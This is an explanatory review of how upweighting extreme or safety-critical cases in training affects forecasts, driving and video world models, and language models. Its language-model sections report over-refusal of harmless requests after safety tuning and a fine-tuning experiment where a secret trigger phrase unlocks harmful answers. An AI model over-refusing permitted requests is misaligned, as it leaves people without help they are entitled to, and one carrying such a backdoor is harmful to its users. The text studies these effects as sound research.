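People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster. If they check forecasts only after extreme events, a forecaster who always predicts calamity will look skilful. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this statistical problem with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

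A simulation demonstrates the problem. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and random noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecast is μ. A second forecast always predicts the average, 0. A third, the "extremist" forecast, predicts μ + 2.5.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| μ (perfect) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
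| 0 (average) | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| μ + 2.5 (extremist) | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast has ten times the error of the perfect forecast overall, but the lowest error on extreme outcomes. This is because a very large outcome usually requires large positive noise as well as a large μ. When the outcome is 2, μ averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by an average of 1.33, while the extremist forecast is too high by an average of 1.17.

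Choosing the cases by their forecasts avoids this bias. On the occasions when the perfect forecast was 1, the outcomes average 1. Choosing cases by forecast rather than by outcome is like weighting by input rather than by outcome, since a forecast uses only what the forecaster knew in advance.

The bias also arises outside disasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) considers a shop that checks its demand forecast after running out of strawberries by midday. Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to look too low on such days. Similarly, a carmaker that tested a collision predictor only on recordings of crashes would favour a model that predicts crashes everywhere. The test also needs recordings of situations that looked just as dangerous but ended safely.

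### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that the true probabilities give the lowest average loss. For a quantity such as wind speed, the forecast is a whole distribution F, where F(z) is the predicted probability that the speed will be at most z. A common proper score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

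CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

Here y is the observed speed, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, whether the wind will stay at or below z. The threshold-weighted version gives some of these questions more weight than others:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

A forecaster interested in gales could set w(z) to 1 above 20 metres per second and to 0 below. The score would then depend only on the predicted probabilities of exceeding 20, 21, 22 and so on.

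This score does not reward exaggeration, because it counts every day, including the calm ones. Suppose the true chance of wind exceeding 20 metres per second is 5%. At that threshold, an honest forecast of 5% has an average Brier score of 0.0475, and an exaggerated forecast of 50% has 0.25, where lower is better. If only the days with gales counted, the honest forecast would have 0.90 and the exaggerated forecast 0.25, so the exaggerated forecast would score better.

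Threshold weighting is a form of input weighting if each combination of a day and a threshold counts as one input. The weight depends on that input, not on the wind speed later observed, so a model that can represent the true distribution still minimises the expected loss by predicting it. However, if the weight is zero below 20 metres per second, the loss doesn't constrain forecasts of ordinary winds, so their accuracy depends on the parameters they share with the forecasts of gales.

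### Training wind forecasts for extremes

Weather services run a physical model of the atmosphere several times with slightly different starting conditions. The resulting forecasts are often biased, and their spread can misrepresent the uncertainty, so statisticians fit a second model to correct them. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) trained this second model with the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Gneiting and Ranjan introduced the score in 2011, and forecasters have long used it to evaluate models.

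Wessel and colleagues corrected the UK Met Office's 48-hour wind forecasts for 124 stations. Their model has only eight parameters and turns the average and spread of 18 forecast runs, along with the time of year, into a probability distribution for the wind speed. They trained it on forecasts from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on the following 15 months. They pooled data from similar stations because training with a weighted score needs a lot of data.

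Training with the threshold-weighted score improved forecasts of extreme winds at several thresholds, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds worse than those of the same model trained with the plain CRPS. Both models learned from the same observations, so the weighting explains both changes.

Theory predicts this trade-off for a misspecified model. Suppose that on most days the wind speed follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4, but that gales are more common than this curve implies. The curve gives a 0.6% chance of exceeding 20 metres per second, but the true chance is 2.3%. A model that can produce only bell curves could match the true chance by raising the standard deviation to 5. But this would make its forecasts for ordinary days too vague, because the range that should contain half of all observations would widen from 10 ± 2.7 to 10 ±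 3.4.

Wessel and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the trade-off. One adjusts the training objective to balance extreme winds against ordinary ones. The other, linear pooling, averages the probabilities from different forecasts. In the example, an equal mix of the two bell curves would give a 1.5% chance of exceeding 20 metres per second and a central range of about 10 ± 3.0. Pooling can help because the trade-off came from restricting the forecast to a single bell curve, and a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one can have a sharper peak and heavier tails than any single bell curve.

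Other researchers have changed the losses of neural weather models to emphasise extremes. Most of these models predict a single number, and some of the weights depend on the observed outcome. Hess and Boers (2022), for example, penalised errors on heavy rain more strongly during training. With a weighted squared error, the best single forecast is

average of (w × y) / average of w,

which differs from the ordinary average by Cov(w, y) / average of w. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none. The best unweighted forecast is 5 mm. If heavy rain has a weight of 5, the best forecast rises to about 18 mm, which is closer to the truth on one day in ten and further from it on the other nine.

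Wessel and colleagues adapted Hess and Boers's weights to their wind model. Observations above the 90th percentile had a weight of 1, and the weight fell exponentially below that, to 0.37 at one standard deviation lower. On the extreme winds in the test set, the weighted model's CRPS was 26% better than that of the same model trained on the plain CRPS. But its Brier score for predicting whether an extreme would occur, calculated over every day in the test set, was 18% worse. It predicted extremes far too often. Repeating extreme cases in the training data instead of weighting them gave a similar result.

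### A world model trained on crashes

Car industry engineers have considered safety-weighted training for some years. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) suggested designing training to improve recognition of pedestrians along the car's path. They also warned that balancing the classes may give the best benchmark scores without being the safest choice.

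*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* combines weights of this kind with new data. Drivers usually resolve a dangerous situation before it becomes a crash, so the recordings in most driving datasets end safely. A world model trained on them may predict safe endings even when a crash is about to happen. The researchers gave three models the starting image and the car's own path from 100 real accidents, half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of cases, compared with 86% for the new model. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, Vista and GEM avoided the crash by making the car leave its given path or keeping the gap to the other vehicle from closing.

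The new model's training set contained 6,194 clips of crashes and 9,445 clips of routine driving. Every part of the image had a base weight of 1, with extra weight added around other road users. During training, the model often received boxes showing where other road users would be in later frames, and the extra weight applied only to frames with these boxes. The weights therefore depended on information given to the model, which makes them input weights.

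This detail also suggests that the accident videos produced most of the improvement. In the collision test, the model received no boxes and had to predict how the others would move. Frames without boxes had no extra weight in training, so the upweighting could help with this task only indirectly, through shared parameters.

In the published ablation, which removed only the extra weight, generated road users followed their prescribed paths less accurately, and the difference was larger for pedestrians than for vehicles. This shows that the weight affects how well the boxes control the video. But the researchers did not repeat the collision test for this version or train a version without the accident videos, so the ablation can't separate the effects of the weight and the videos on the collision test. Comparisons with Vista and GEM can't separate them either, because those models differ from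 the new one in more than their data and weighting.

The researchers also tested the models on routine driving. On 100 clips from nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, none of the three models generated a false collision more than 1% of the time. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident dataset, the new model generated false collisions in four (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%) and the other two models in one each (2%). The new model's videos of routine driving were about as realistic as the others' or more so. These results are reassuring about the finished model, but we can't tell whether the weights made its predictions of routine driving worse without comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

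The uneventful clips were also easy cases, because the researchers took them from the earliest part of each accident video, before anything abnormal had happened. A harder test would use near misses, which look dangerous but end safely. The model may overestimate the risk in these cases because crashes made up 41% of its training examples. Including so many crashes is a form of outcome weighting. If one clip in 10,000 on real roads ended in a crash, and the selection depended only on the outcome, the mix would multiply the odds of a crash by about 7,000. A near miss with a true crash risk of 0.1% would then get a predicted risk of 87%.

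This calculation probably overstates the effect, since crash videos differ from routine ones in many visible ways. About 80% of the model's training examples from the accident dataset were crashes, yet it predicted safe endings for 92% of the uneventful clips from the same source. This is evidence that the model responds to what is happening on the road. Inflated odds would do little harm in such clear cases and matter most when the scene is ambiguous.

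In six trials with a real van, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy across the van's path and used the world models to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to braking in all 30 test frames, and Vista in 9. Before the crossing, when driving on was correct, Vista made no errors. The new model led to unnecessary braking in 3 of 30 frames, each the last frame before the dummy moved. The researchers attribute these errors to ambiguous images at that moment. A model that overestimates the chance of a crash would also make errors at that moment, and six trials are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

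They also tested the model on 200 simulated scenes in which two driving systems had proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Choosing between the paths with the new model gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for a perfect choice. Because every scene included one clearly bad path, the result doesn't show how the model would affect driving in ordinary scenes.

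The researchers also upweighted turns by repeating each clip of a left or right turn five times, which raised the share of turns from 13% to 42%. The car's path is one of the model's inputs, so this is input weighting and should not distort the predictions for a given path. But it cut the effective sample size from 15,639 clips to about 8,800. The researchers didn't compare this model with one trained on the original mix, so the benefit of repeating the turns is unknown.

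### Weighting the parts of a scene that an action changes

*CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a matched comparison for a different kind of world model, one that generates video of what will happen after an action, such as a movement of a robot arm or a camera. Most of each video is background that the action doesn't affect, so errors there dominate an ordinary average loss. The method gives more weight to the parts that the action changes.

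The model's own predictions determine which parts of the video get more weight. During training, the model predicts the same video twice, once with the action and once without. The method divides the video into small patches, weights each patch in proportion to the difference between its two predictions, and rescales the weights to average 1. In a random 10% of cases, it removes the action and gives every patch a weight of 1. This trains the model to predict without an action and keeps each patch's average weight at 0.1 or more.

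Because the average weight is fixed at 1, any weight that the affected patches gain comes from the background. If an action affects a tenth of the patches and their average weight is 5, the other patches must average about 0.56. The affected patches' share of the total weight then rises from 10% to 50%.

Fang and colleagues prove a result about a single small training step. Let a_i measure how much a step based on patch i would reduce the average loss in the affected region. With a step size of η, weighted training lowers that region's loss by more than equal weights would, and the difference is approximately

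η × Cov(weight_i, a_i).

The covariance, taken over all patches, is positive if patches with larger weights also tend to be more useful for the affected region. Fang and colleagues expect this because a step based on a patch in the region directly reduces that patch's error.

The same algebra applies to the background, although the paper doesn't work it out. Background patches generally reduce background error the most, and they have below-average weights. The covariance is therefore likely to be negative, so the background improves more slowly than with equal weights. If the patches shared no parameters, the affected region in the example would learn 5 times as fast, and the background a little over half as fast.

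Fang and colleagues also show that when training with equal weights has stopped because the gradients from the two regions cancel, weighted training can still reduce the loss in the affected region. But the same step must increase the background's loss, because the background's gradient is exactly opposite at that point. When the affected region is a tenth of the video, its average loss falls by nine times as much as the background's average rises. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much the background matters to the model's users.

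Uneven weights also make each training step noisier. Fang and colleagues bound the increase in variance by the average squared weight, which is 1 under equal weights and 2.8 in the example. This average equals the number of patches divided by the effective sample size, so the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 36% of the patches. The increase is small early in training, when the weights are nearly equal, and grows as the weights concentrate on fewer patches.

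The weights may also change the best prediction. The method calculates them from a partly blurred copy of the real future video, so they can depend on the outcome the model is supposed to predict. As with the weighted rain forecast, the best prediction then shifts by Cov(weight, target) / average weight. Suppose a robot reaching for a cup moves it 10 cm half the time and misses it the other half. The best unweighted forecast is 5 cm. If the cup's patches have an average weight of 2.8 when it moves and 1 when it doesn't, the best weighted forecast is 7.4 cm.

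Fang and colleagues argue that the shift should be small because the two predictions use the same blurred video, so anything common to both cancels out, and because the weight ignores the direction of the difference. Ignoring the direction wouldn't help with the cup, however, because the bias there comes from whether the cup moves at all. The paper reports no measurement of the shift. One could measure it in a simulator by repeating the same action many times and comparing the average prediction with the average result.

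The experiments covered camera movements, human poses and two sets of simulated robot tasks. In each case, the weighted and unweighted models had the same starting parameters, data, order of examples and number of training steps, so extra data can't explain the differences in their scores. The overall benchmark score rose with weighting from 0.641 to 0.661 for camera movements, from 0.742 to 0.775 for poses, and from 57.7 to 61.8 and from 62.4 to 63.1 for the two sets of robot tasks.

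Some individual scores fell. In the pose videos, background consistency dropped from 0.927 to 0.920 and motion smoothness from 0.969 to 0.961. On RoboTwin, a set of robot tasks, a measure of photometric consistency fell from 0.123 to 0.099. For camera movements, one measure of how well the video followed the intended path fell from 0.621 to 0.547. This last drop is surprising because the path is the action the weights were supposed to emphasise. Fang and colleagues don't report the prediction error in the background, so these quality scores give only a rough idea of how much the weighting worsened predictions there.

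The gains also depended heavily on two settings, the share of cases without an action and the amount of noise used to blur the video when calculating the weights.

| Training | RoboTwin score | Camera score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62.35 | 0.641 |
| Weighted, 10% without action, noise 0.50 | 63.13 | 0.661 |
| Weighted, 5% without action | 62.83 | 0.545 |
| Weighted, 15% without action | 61.91 | 0.580 |
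| Weighted, 20% without action | 61.40 | 0.547 |
| Weighted, noise 0.25 | 61.09 | 0.565 |
| Weighted, noise 0.75 | 62.27 | 0.617 |

On camera movements, all five alternative settings did worse than equal weights, and on RoboTwin four of the five did. If Fang and colleagues picked the default settings because they scored best on these benchmarks, the results overstate what a developer could expect on a new task. The tables also don't show the variation between runs, so the gain of 0.8 points on RoboTwin could be partly due to chance. Tuning both models equally and choosing the settings on separate data would give a fairer comparison.

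At the earliest checkpoints, the model with equal weights often scored higher, probably because it quickly learned the large, easy background. The weighted model caught up and was generally ahead later. In the image classifiers that Byrd and Lipton studied, by contrast, the effect of weights faded with long training. The two results are compatible because the video models trained for at most 5,000 steps and had not fitted their data exactly.

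### When safer driving means slower driving

A drawback can appear in an agent's behaviour but not in prediction scores. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to drive in a simple racing game. A person watched pairs of short clips from a learned simulator, said whether the car in each clip stayed safely on the road, and then chose the better clip. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers, and the agent planned its driving to get a high predicted reward.

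The emphasis on safety came from the training labels. If one clip was safe and the other was not, the label for the safe clip was 1, meaning complete preference. If both were safe, the label for the preferred clip was only 0.75. A comparison version used 1 in both cases. Kazantzidis and colleagues compare their labels to importance weights, because labels further from 0.5 produce larger gradients when the reward model is undecided. But unlike input weights, these labels also change the best answer. The reward model converts the difference D between two clips' total rewards into a preference probability of e^D / (1 + e^D). A label of μ is therefore matched exactly when

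D = ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

D is 1.1 for a label of 0.75 but has no finite limit for a label of 1, so the penalty for unsafe driving can keep growing while the reward for driving well stays modest.

After 500 comparisons, the agent trained with the safety labels spent significantly less time on the grass than the baseline (p = 0.0215), but its game score, which mainly rewards covering new track, was also significantly lower (p = 0.0058). It slowed down for turns that the baseline took at speed and sometimes missed. Here the researchers measured the lost performance directly, although they ran each model only ten times. Raising the safety label while keeping the number of comparisons at 500 reduced the time on the grass. This suggests that the labels caused the improvement, although the answers about safety also gave the reward model information that a plain preference would not.

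In a harder version of the game, the agent also had to avoid potholes. When leaving the road was labelled 1 and hitting a pothole 0.95, the agent almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the labels had the opposite effect. The small difference between 1 and 0.95 can matter because lowering the label replaces an unlimited reward difference with one of 2.9.

The researchers then added other cars and lowered only the label for hitting them, from 1 to 0.98. As expected, the agent hit more cars. It also hit slightly more potholes, even though their label was still 1, because collisions pushed it into them. A test of the reward model's accuracy on potholes could have missed this effect, since the collisions happened after the agent had chosen its path.

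## Safety data in language-model training

A language model is a learned predictor that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its safety-critical inputs include requests for help with serious harm, such as a request for instructions to make a poison. In pretraining, when the model learns from a large body of general text, developers can draw more of the text from chosen sources. In fine-tuning, which comes later and shapes how the model responds to users, they can upweight safety-critical inputs by adding more safety examples or by multiplying the loss on particular examples by a factor greater than one.

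The typical error on inputs that upweighting was not meant to affect is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse to explain how to kill weeds. It is hard to tell how much over-refusal comes from upweighting, because developers who upweight safety data usually add new examples and new kinds of answers at the same time.

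### Adding safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the training set, made its answers substantially less harmful.

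Training with 2,000 safety examples barely changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks. It scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a reading test, compared with 77.2% without any safety examples, and 79.3% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, compared with 79.7%. But it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that were worded like harmful ones. General benchmarks can easily fail to detect this problem, because if one ordinary request in a thousand looks harmful, refusing half of those requests lowers the overall success rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

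A larger share of safety data could cause over-refusal. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request based only on whether it contains the word "kill". The word appears harmlessly in 20 of the 20,000 general instructions, and in 2% of the safety examples, all of which end in a refusal. With 100 safety examples, 2 of the 22 requests containing the word end in a refusal, or 9%. With 2,000 safety examples, 40 of 60 do, or 67%. A model that uses the whole request can refuse the harmful requests and answer the others at either share, so the trade-off comes from the model being misspecified or not having finished learning.

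Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data had too few examples like the harmless prompts in the test. Adding 40 harmless requests with the word "kill" would lower the refusal rate in the example from 67% to 40%. It would also give the model more evidence about what distinguishes killing weeds from killing people, which reweighting the existing examples can't provide.

Increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 doesn't isolate the effect of weight. It raises their share of the training data from 0.5% to 9%, but it also adds 1,900 new prompts and answers. A cleaner test would compare 2,000 distinct examples with 100 examples that each have a weight of 20. To test the effect of the answers, researchers could keep the prompts and their weights the same and replace curt refusals with explanations or safe alternatives.

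The phrasing of safety examples matters separately from their share of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on safety examples phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") and others on the same numbers of examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?"). The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often.

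Over-refusal can also develop without refusals in the training data. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) compared the approach of Bianchi and colleagues with a method that uses no refusal examples. Under both methods, over-refusal was minimal early in training, then got worse as the models became safer. The paper concludes that refusal examples aren't the cause, but they could still make the problem worse. Two models may also differ in over-refusal just because one trained for longer, so comparisons of different weights on safety data should match the models for training time or safety.

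*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) analyses the structure of the responses in safety data to find ways to reduce false refusals, also called over-refusal. This approach changes the responses the model learns from rather than their weight in training.

An alternative is to train a separate filter. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a classifier that blocks a language model's story continuations if someone gets injured in them. The researchers searched for injuries that the classifier missed and added them to its training data. This made it more robust to attacks like the ones it had trained on, but did not eliminate failures. Because the classifier had got the added examples wrong, the improvement came from new information as well as from a greater emphasis on injuries. For such a filter, the equivalent of over-refusal is blocking a harmless story.

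### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training appears to reduce performance more in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) fine-tuned models that had already completed reasoning training on safety data. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of plain refusals, made the models less harmful but lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.2 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.6 points in another model, LIMO.

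The researchers also tried SafeChain, a safety dataset with answers from a larger DeepSeek model. They suspected that answers closer to the model's own style would damage its reasoning less. However, SafeChain also reduced the DeepSeek model's harmfulness less, so the trade-off remained.

Bianchi and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning caused no loss of general performance on their benchmarks, so *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in defining the safety tax as a loss that such training will "inevitably" cause. One difference is that Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples with ordinary ones, while *Safety Tax* used a separate stage for safety training. Reasoning problems had a weight of zero during that stage, so nothing in the loss directly penalised worse reasoning. The *Safety Tax* result is therefore a reason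 not to train on safety data alone, but it is little evidence of how raising the safety share of a mixed dataset from 2% to 5% would affect general performance.

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety alignment and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the tax is

J(θ₀) − J(θ)

whenever this is positive. The definition attributes the whole drop to safety alignment, but other fine-tuning can also make a model worse at reasoning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no safety examples. Its accuracy on new problems from the same set fell from 86.7% to 65.8%, a larger drop than in *Safety Tax*. The models and training settings differ, so this doesn't explain the earlier result. It does show why a study of the safety tax needs a control model that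 trains for the same number of steps on harmless data with answers of similar length.

Answer length may matter because a model trained only on short refusals could stop reasoning at length. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. It also describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. Neither approach requires changing the weight of safety examples. According to the 2025 survey, a slight safety tax remained after earlier attempts to reduce it.

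### Setting weights from predicted risk

Goel and colleagues studied the problem of keeping a safe model safe when someone fine-tunes it on new data. Even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and a few hundred harmful examples can almost eliminate them. Their method weights two parts of the loss differently for different inputs:

α × (loss on the training answer) + β × (divergence from the original model).

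A risk predictor gives each batch of training examples a score s between 0 and 1, which sets the weights:

β = 0.1 + 0.8s and α = 1 − β.

The model learns mainly from the training answer when the predicted risk is low, but as the risk gets high, the loss mainly keeps the model close to its original behaviour. One version of the risk predictor is a linear classifier that uses the model's internal activations from before the model starts to answer. The other uses a second language model to judge how harmful generated answers are.

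The first version is input weighting, since the score depends only on the prompt, but it also changes the best prediction. With the form of divergence that the paper's appendix uses to compute the loss, the optimum for each token is

α × (frequency in the training answers) + β × (probability under the original model).

Suppose the training data always comply with a harmful request and the original model would comply 1% of the time. If we treat compliance as a single yes-or-no choice, the probability of complying that minimizes the loss is 90% when s = 0 and 11% when s = 1. An ordinary example weight can lose its effect once a large network fits every example, but this weight keeps its effect because no prediction can match both the training answer and the original model.

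Goel and colleagues tested the method on five models with three to eight billion parameters. The table shows ranges across the models and, for the mixed data, across proportions of harmful examples. The usefulness averages are calculated from their results for individual models.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Plain fine-tuning | Risk-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful examples | Harmful answers to harmful requests | 96–97% | 2–9% |
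| General instructions, 1–9% harmful | Harmful answers to harmful requests | 63–95% | 1–9% |
| General instructions, 1–9% harmful | Average win rate on ordinary instructions | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| School maths problems | Harmful answers to harmful requests | 11–29% | 1–19% |
| School maths problems | Average maths accuracy | 68.6% | 72.2% |

The method made the models much safer but slightly less useful on ordinary instructions. Its win rate was lower than that of plain fine-tuning in 21 of the 25 comparisons reported by Goel and colleagues, although they describe slight improvements in usefulness when the data contained more harmful examples. On maths, all five models were more accurate with risk-based weights than with plain fine-tuning, but four were still less accurate than before fine-tuning. The weights probably helped by keeping the models closer to the originals, which preserved some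 of the skills that plain fine-tuning damaged.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of the weights. They fine-tuned two models on the same 300 harmful examples, with fixed values of α and β, the weights on the two parts of the loss. With β at 0.1, both models gave harmful answers to more than 89% of harmful requests. Raising β to 0.9 reduced this to 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Since the examples and answers were the same, the difference must come from the balance between the two parts of the loss.

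The same experiment weakens the case for adapting the weights. With risk-based weights, the two models scored 9.1% and 6.7%, almost the same as with β fixed at 0.9. All 300 examples were harmful, so a good risk predictor would keep β near its maximum throughout. Adaptive weights should have an advantage on mixed data, where they can relax the penalty for harmless examples. But the mixed-data results compare them with plain fine-tuning and with an earlier defence that mainly protects the first few tokens of each answer, not with a fixed penalty, so they do not settle the paper's larger claim that the trade-off between safety and usefulness results from non-adaptive training.

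Weights that depend only on the input also treat good and bad answers alike. In another test, Goel and colleagues trained models on 300 harmful requests. Half were followed by refusals, and the other half contained a secret trigger phrase and were followed by harmful answers. Plain fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers from 19% to 3% without the trigger, but the rate with it was 90%. With risk-based weights, the rate was 13% without the trigger and 18% with it, probably because a high risk score made the model learn less from both the refusals and the harmful answers.

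Over-refusal could persist for a similar reason. Suppose the original model refuses a harmless question about weedkiller 60% of the time, and a developer adds examples in which the question is always answered. The best refusal rate falls to 6% if the risk score is 0, but only to 30% if the question's wording raises the score to 0.5. Goel and colleagues don't list over-refusal among their main findings, and it might not show up in their scores on maths and general instructions, just as it didn't in the benchmarks in the 2023 study.

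### When a topic loses weight and still improves

During pretraining, a model can sometimes get better at a topic when that topic's share of the data falls. The best-known evidence comes from *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which studied how to mix text from different sources, called domains. Its main dataset was The Pile, which has 22 domains, including web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers.

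DoReMi first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the domain weights with the group DRO algorithm described earlier. The algorithm uses each domain's excess loss instead of its loss. Excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, with negative values for individual tokens counted as zero. The domains where the proxy is furthest behind the reference model therefore gain weight. DoReMi then averages the weights over the proxy's training run and trains a much larger model on text sampled in those proportions.

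Using excess loss avoids wasting weight on text that no model can predict. Random strings of characters always have a high loss, so ordinary group DRO would keep increasing their weight. Their excess loss stays near zero because the reference model can't predict them either.

DoReMi used a proxy model with 280 million parameters to set a new mixture of training data. The share of one set of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4% and Wikipedia fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. Xie and colleagues then trained models with eight billion parameters on the old and new mixtures, using the same number of tokens. The new mixture lowered the loss in all 22 domains, including those whose share had fallen, and reduced the average loss from 1.64 to 1.40. It also raised average accuracy on five question-answering and language tasks by 6.5 points.

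This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the weights, since the model size, domains and training length were the same. But when training covers only part of a large dataset, a domain's weight also determines how much distinct text is drawn from it. The batch size and number of steps imply at most about 11 billion tokens of arXiv text under the old mixture and 0.4 billion under the new one. The result therefore combines the effect of weighting with the effect of training on more or fewer documents.

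Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs little data from some domains, either because the text is so predictable that a few examples are enough or because it is so unpredictable that there is little to learn beyond general word frequencies. Training can then include more text of medium difficulty, which may teach the model things that are useful in every domain.

Other text would have to contribute a lot to explain the arXiv result. ArXiv lost 10 percentage points of the mixture, so all other text together gained only 10 points. If every token contributed a fixed amount, and all other text were equally useful for predicting scientific papers, each token of other text would have to teach the model as much about those papers as an arXiv token to make up for the loss. The result is easier to explain if the model already had more arXiv text than it needed, or if the extra web pages were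 much more useful than the text they replaced.

Training on more web text could help a model predict scientific papers, but training on more safety refusals could make it refuse a harmless question about weeds. DoReMi therefore shows that predictions on ordinary inputs don't have to get worse when those inputs get less weight, but it doesn't show that they never will. Its domains are also broad, so a lower average loss on scientific papers could hide worse predictions in a small field.

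### Later tests of DoReMi

Later experiments have found more losses in individual domains. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on SlimPajama, a text collection with seven domains. They compared DoReMi's weights with the collection's natural proportions in runs of about 6 billion and 30 billion tokens.

| Domain | Loss at 6 billion tokens, natural → DoReMi | Loss at 30 billion tokens, natural → DoReMi |
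|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 4.28 → 4.11 | 3.72 → 3.73 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 4.53 → 4.36 | 3.51 → 3.50 |
| Stack Exchange | 3.40 → 3.79 | 2.85 → 2.71 |
| Wikipedia | 3.55 → 4.00 | 3.22 → 2.99 |
| GitHub (code) | 2.64 → 3.42 | 3.16 → 2.97 |
| arXiv | 3.51 → 3.41 | 4.54 → 4.44 |
| Books | 4.78 → 4.66 | 5.33 → 5.21 |

At 6 billion tokens, DoReMi lowered the overall loss from 4.22 to 4.13 but made predictions much worse in three domains. Computer code was the worst affected, with perplexity rising from 14 to 31. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and it roughly measures how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. At 30 billion tokens, predictions got worse only on CommonCrawl, and the change was slight.

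The unmodified mixture had a higher loss on arXiv, books and code at 30 billion tokens than at 6 billion, although more training should lower the loss. The two experiments may therefore differ in test data or other conditions, so comparing them may not show whether more data reduces competition between domains. Liang and colleagues also report that DoReMi improved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but all the scores were between 25% and 26%, and guessing would give 25%.

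*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoReMi and other mixing methods on six combinations of SlimPajama domains, using models with 160 million parameters. No method consistently beat giving every domain the same share. Xie and colleagues' main test, on The Pile, instead compared DoReMi with the dataset's default proportions. A method may improve on poor default proportions without improving on an equal split.

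Chen and colleagues also found that DoReMi assumes training on one domain does not affect the loss on others. They describe each mixing method by a table of numbers showing how much training on each domain affects the loss on every other. In DoReMi's table, all the numbers linking different domains are zero, so the method chooses its weights as if training on web text had no effect on the loss on scientific papers. Yet Xie and colleagues attribute DoReMi's success partly to this kind of transfer between domains. If they are right, its good results on The Pile may be partly due to luck.

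*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results on average. On SlimPajama, DoReMi had a validation perplexity of 3.30, compared with 4.13 for equal shares. But the paper describes the gains from DoReMi and similar methods as unstable, with worse performance on rarer kinds of text.

Part of the instability comes from the weights. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi gave arXiv 25% of the total weight after 1,000 steps of proxy training but 6% after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes similar swings to noisy loss measurements when the proxy model passes through the data only once. Two developers using the same method on the same data could therefore give a domain very different weights if they stopped proxy training at different points.

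### Does a larger model reduce the competition?

A larger model has more capacity, so it might learn an upweighted topic without getting worse at others. The DoReMi experiments don't show a simple trend. When the proxy model that set the weights was the same size as the final model, the reweighted data improved performance on all 22 domains at 280 million parameters but only 19 at one billion. A final model with eight billion parameters improved on all 22, whichever of four proxy sizes supplied the weights. The mixtures differed between these tests, so model size can't explain the whole pattern.

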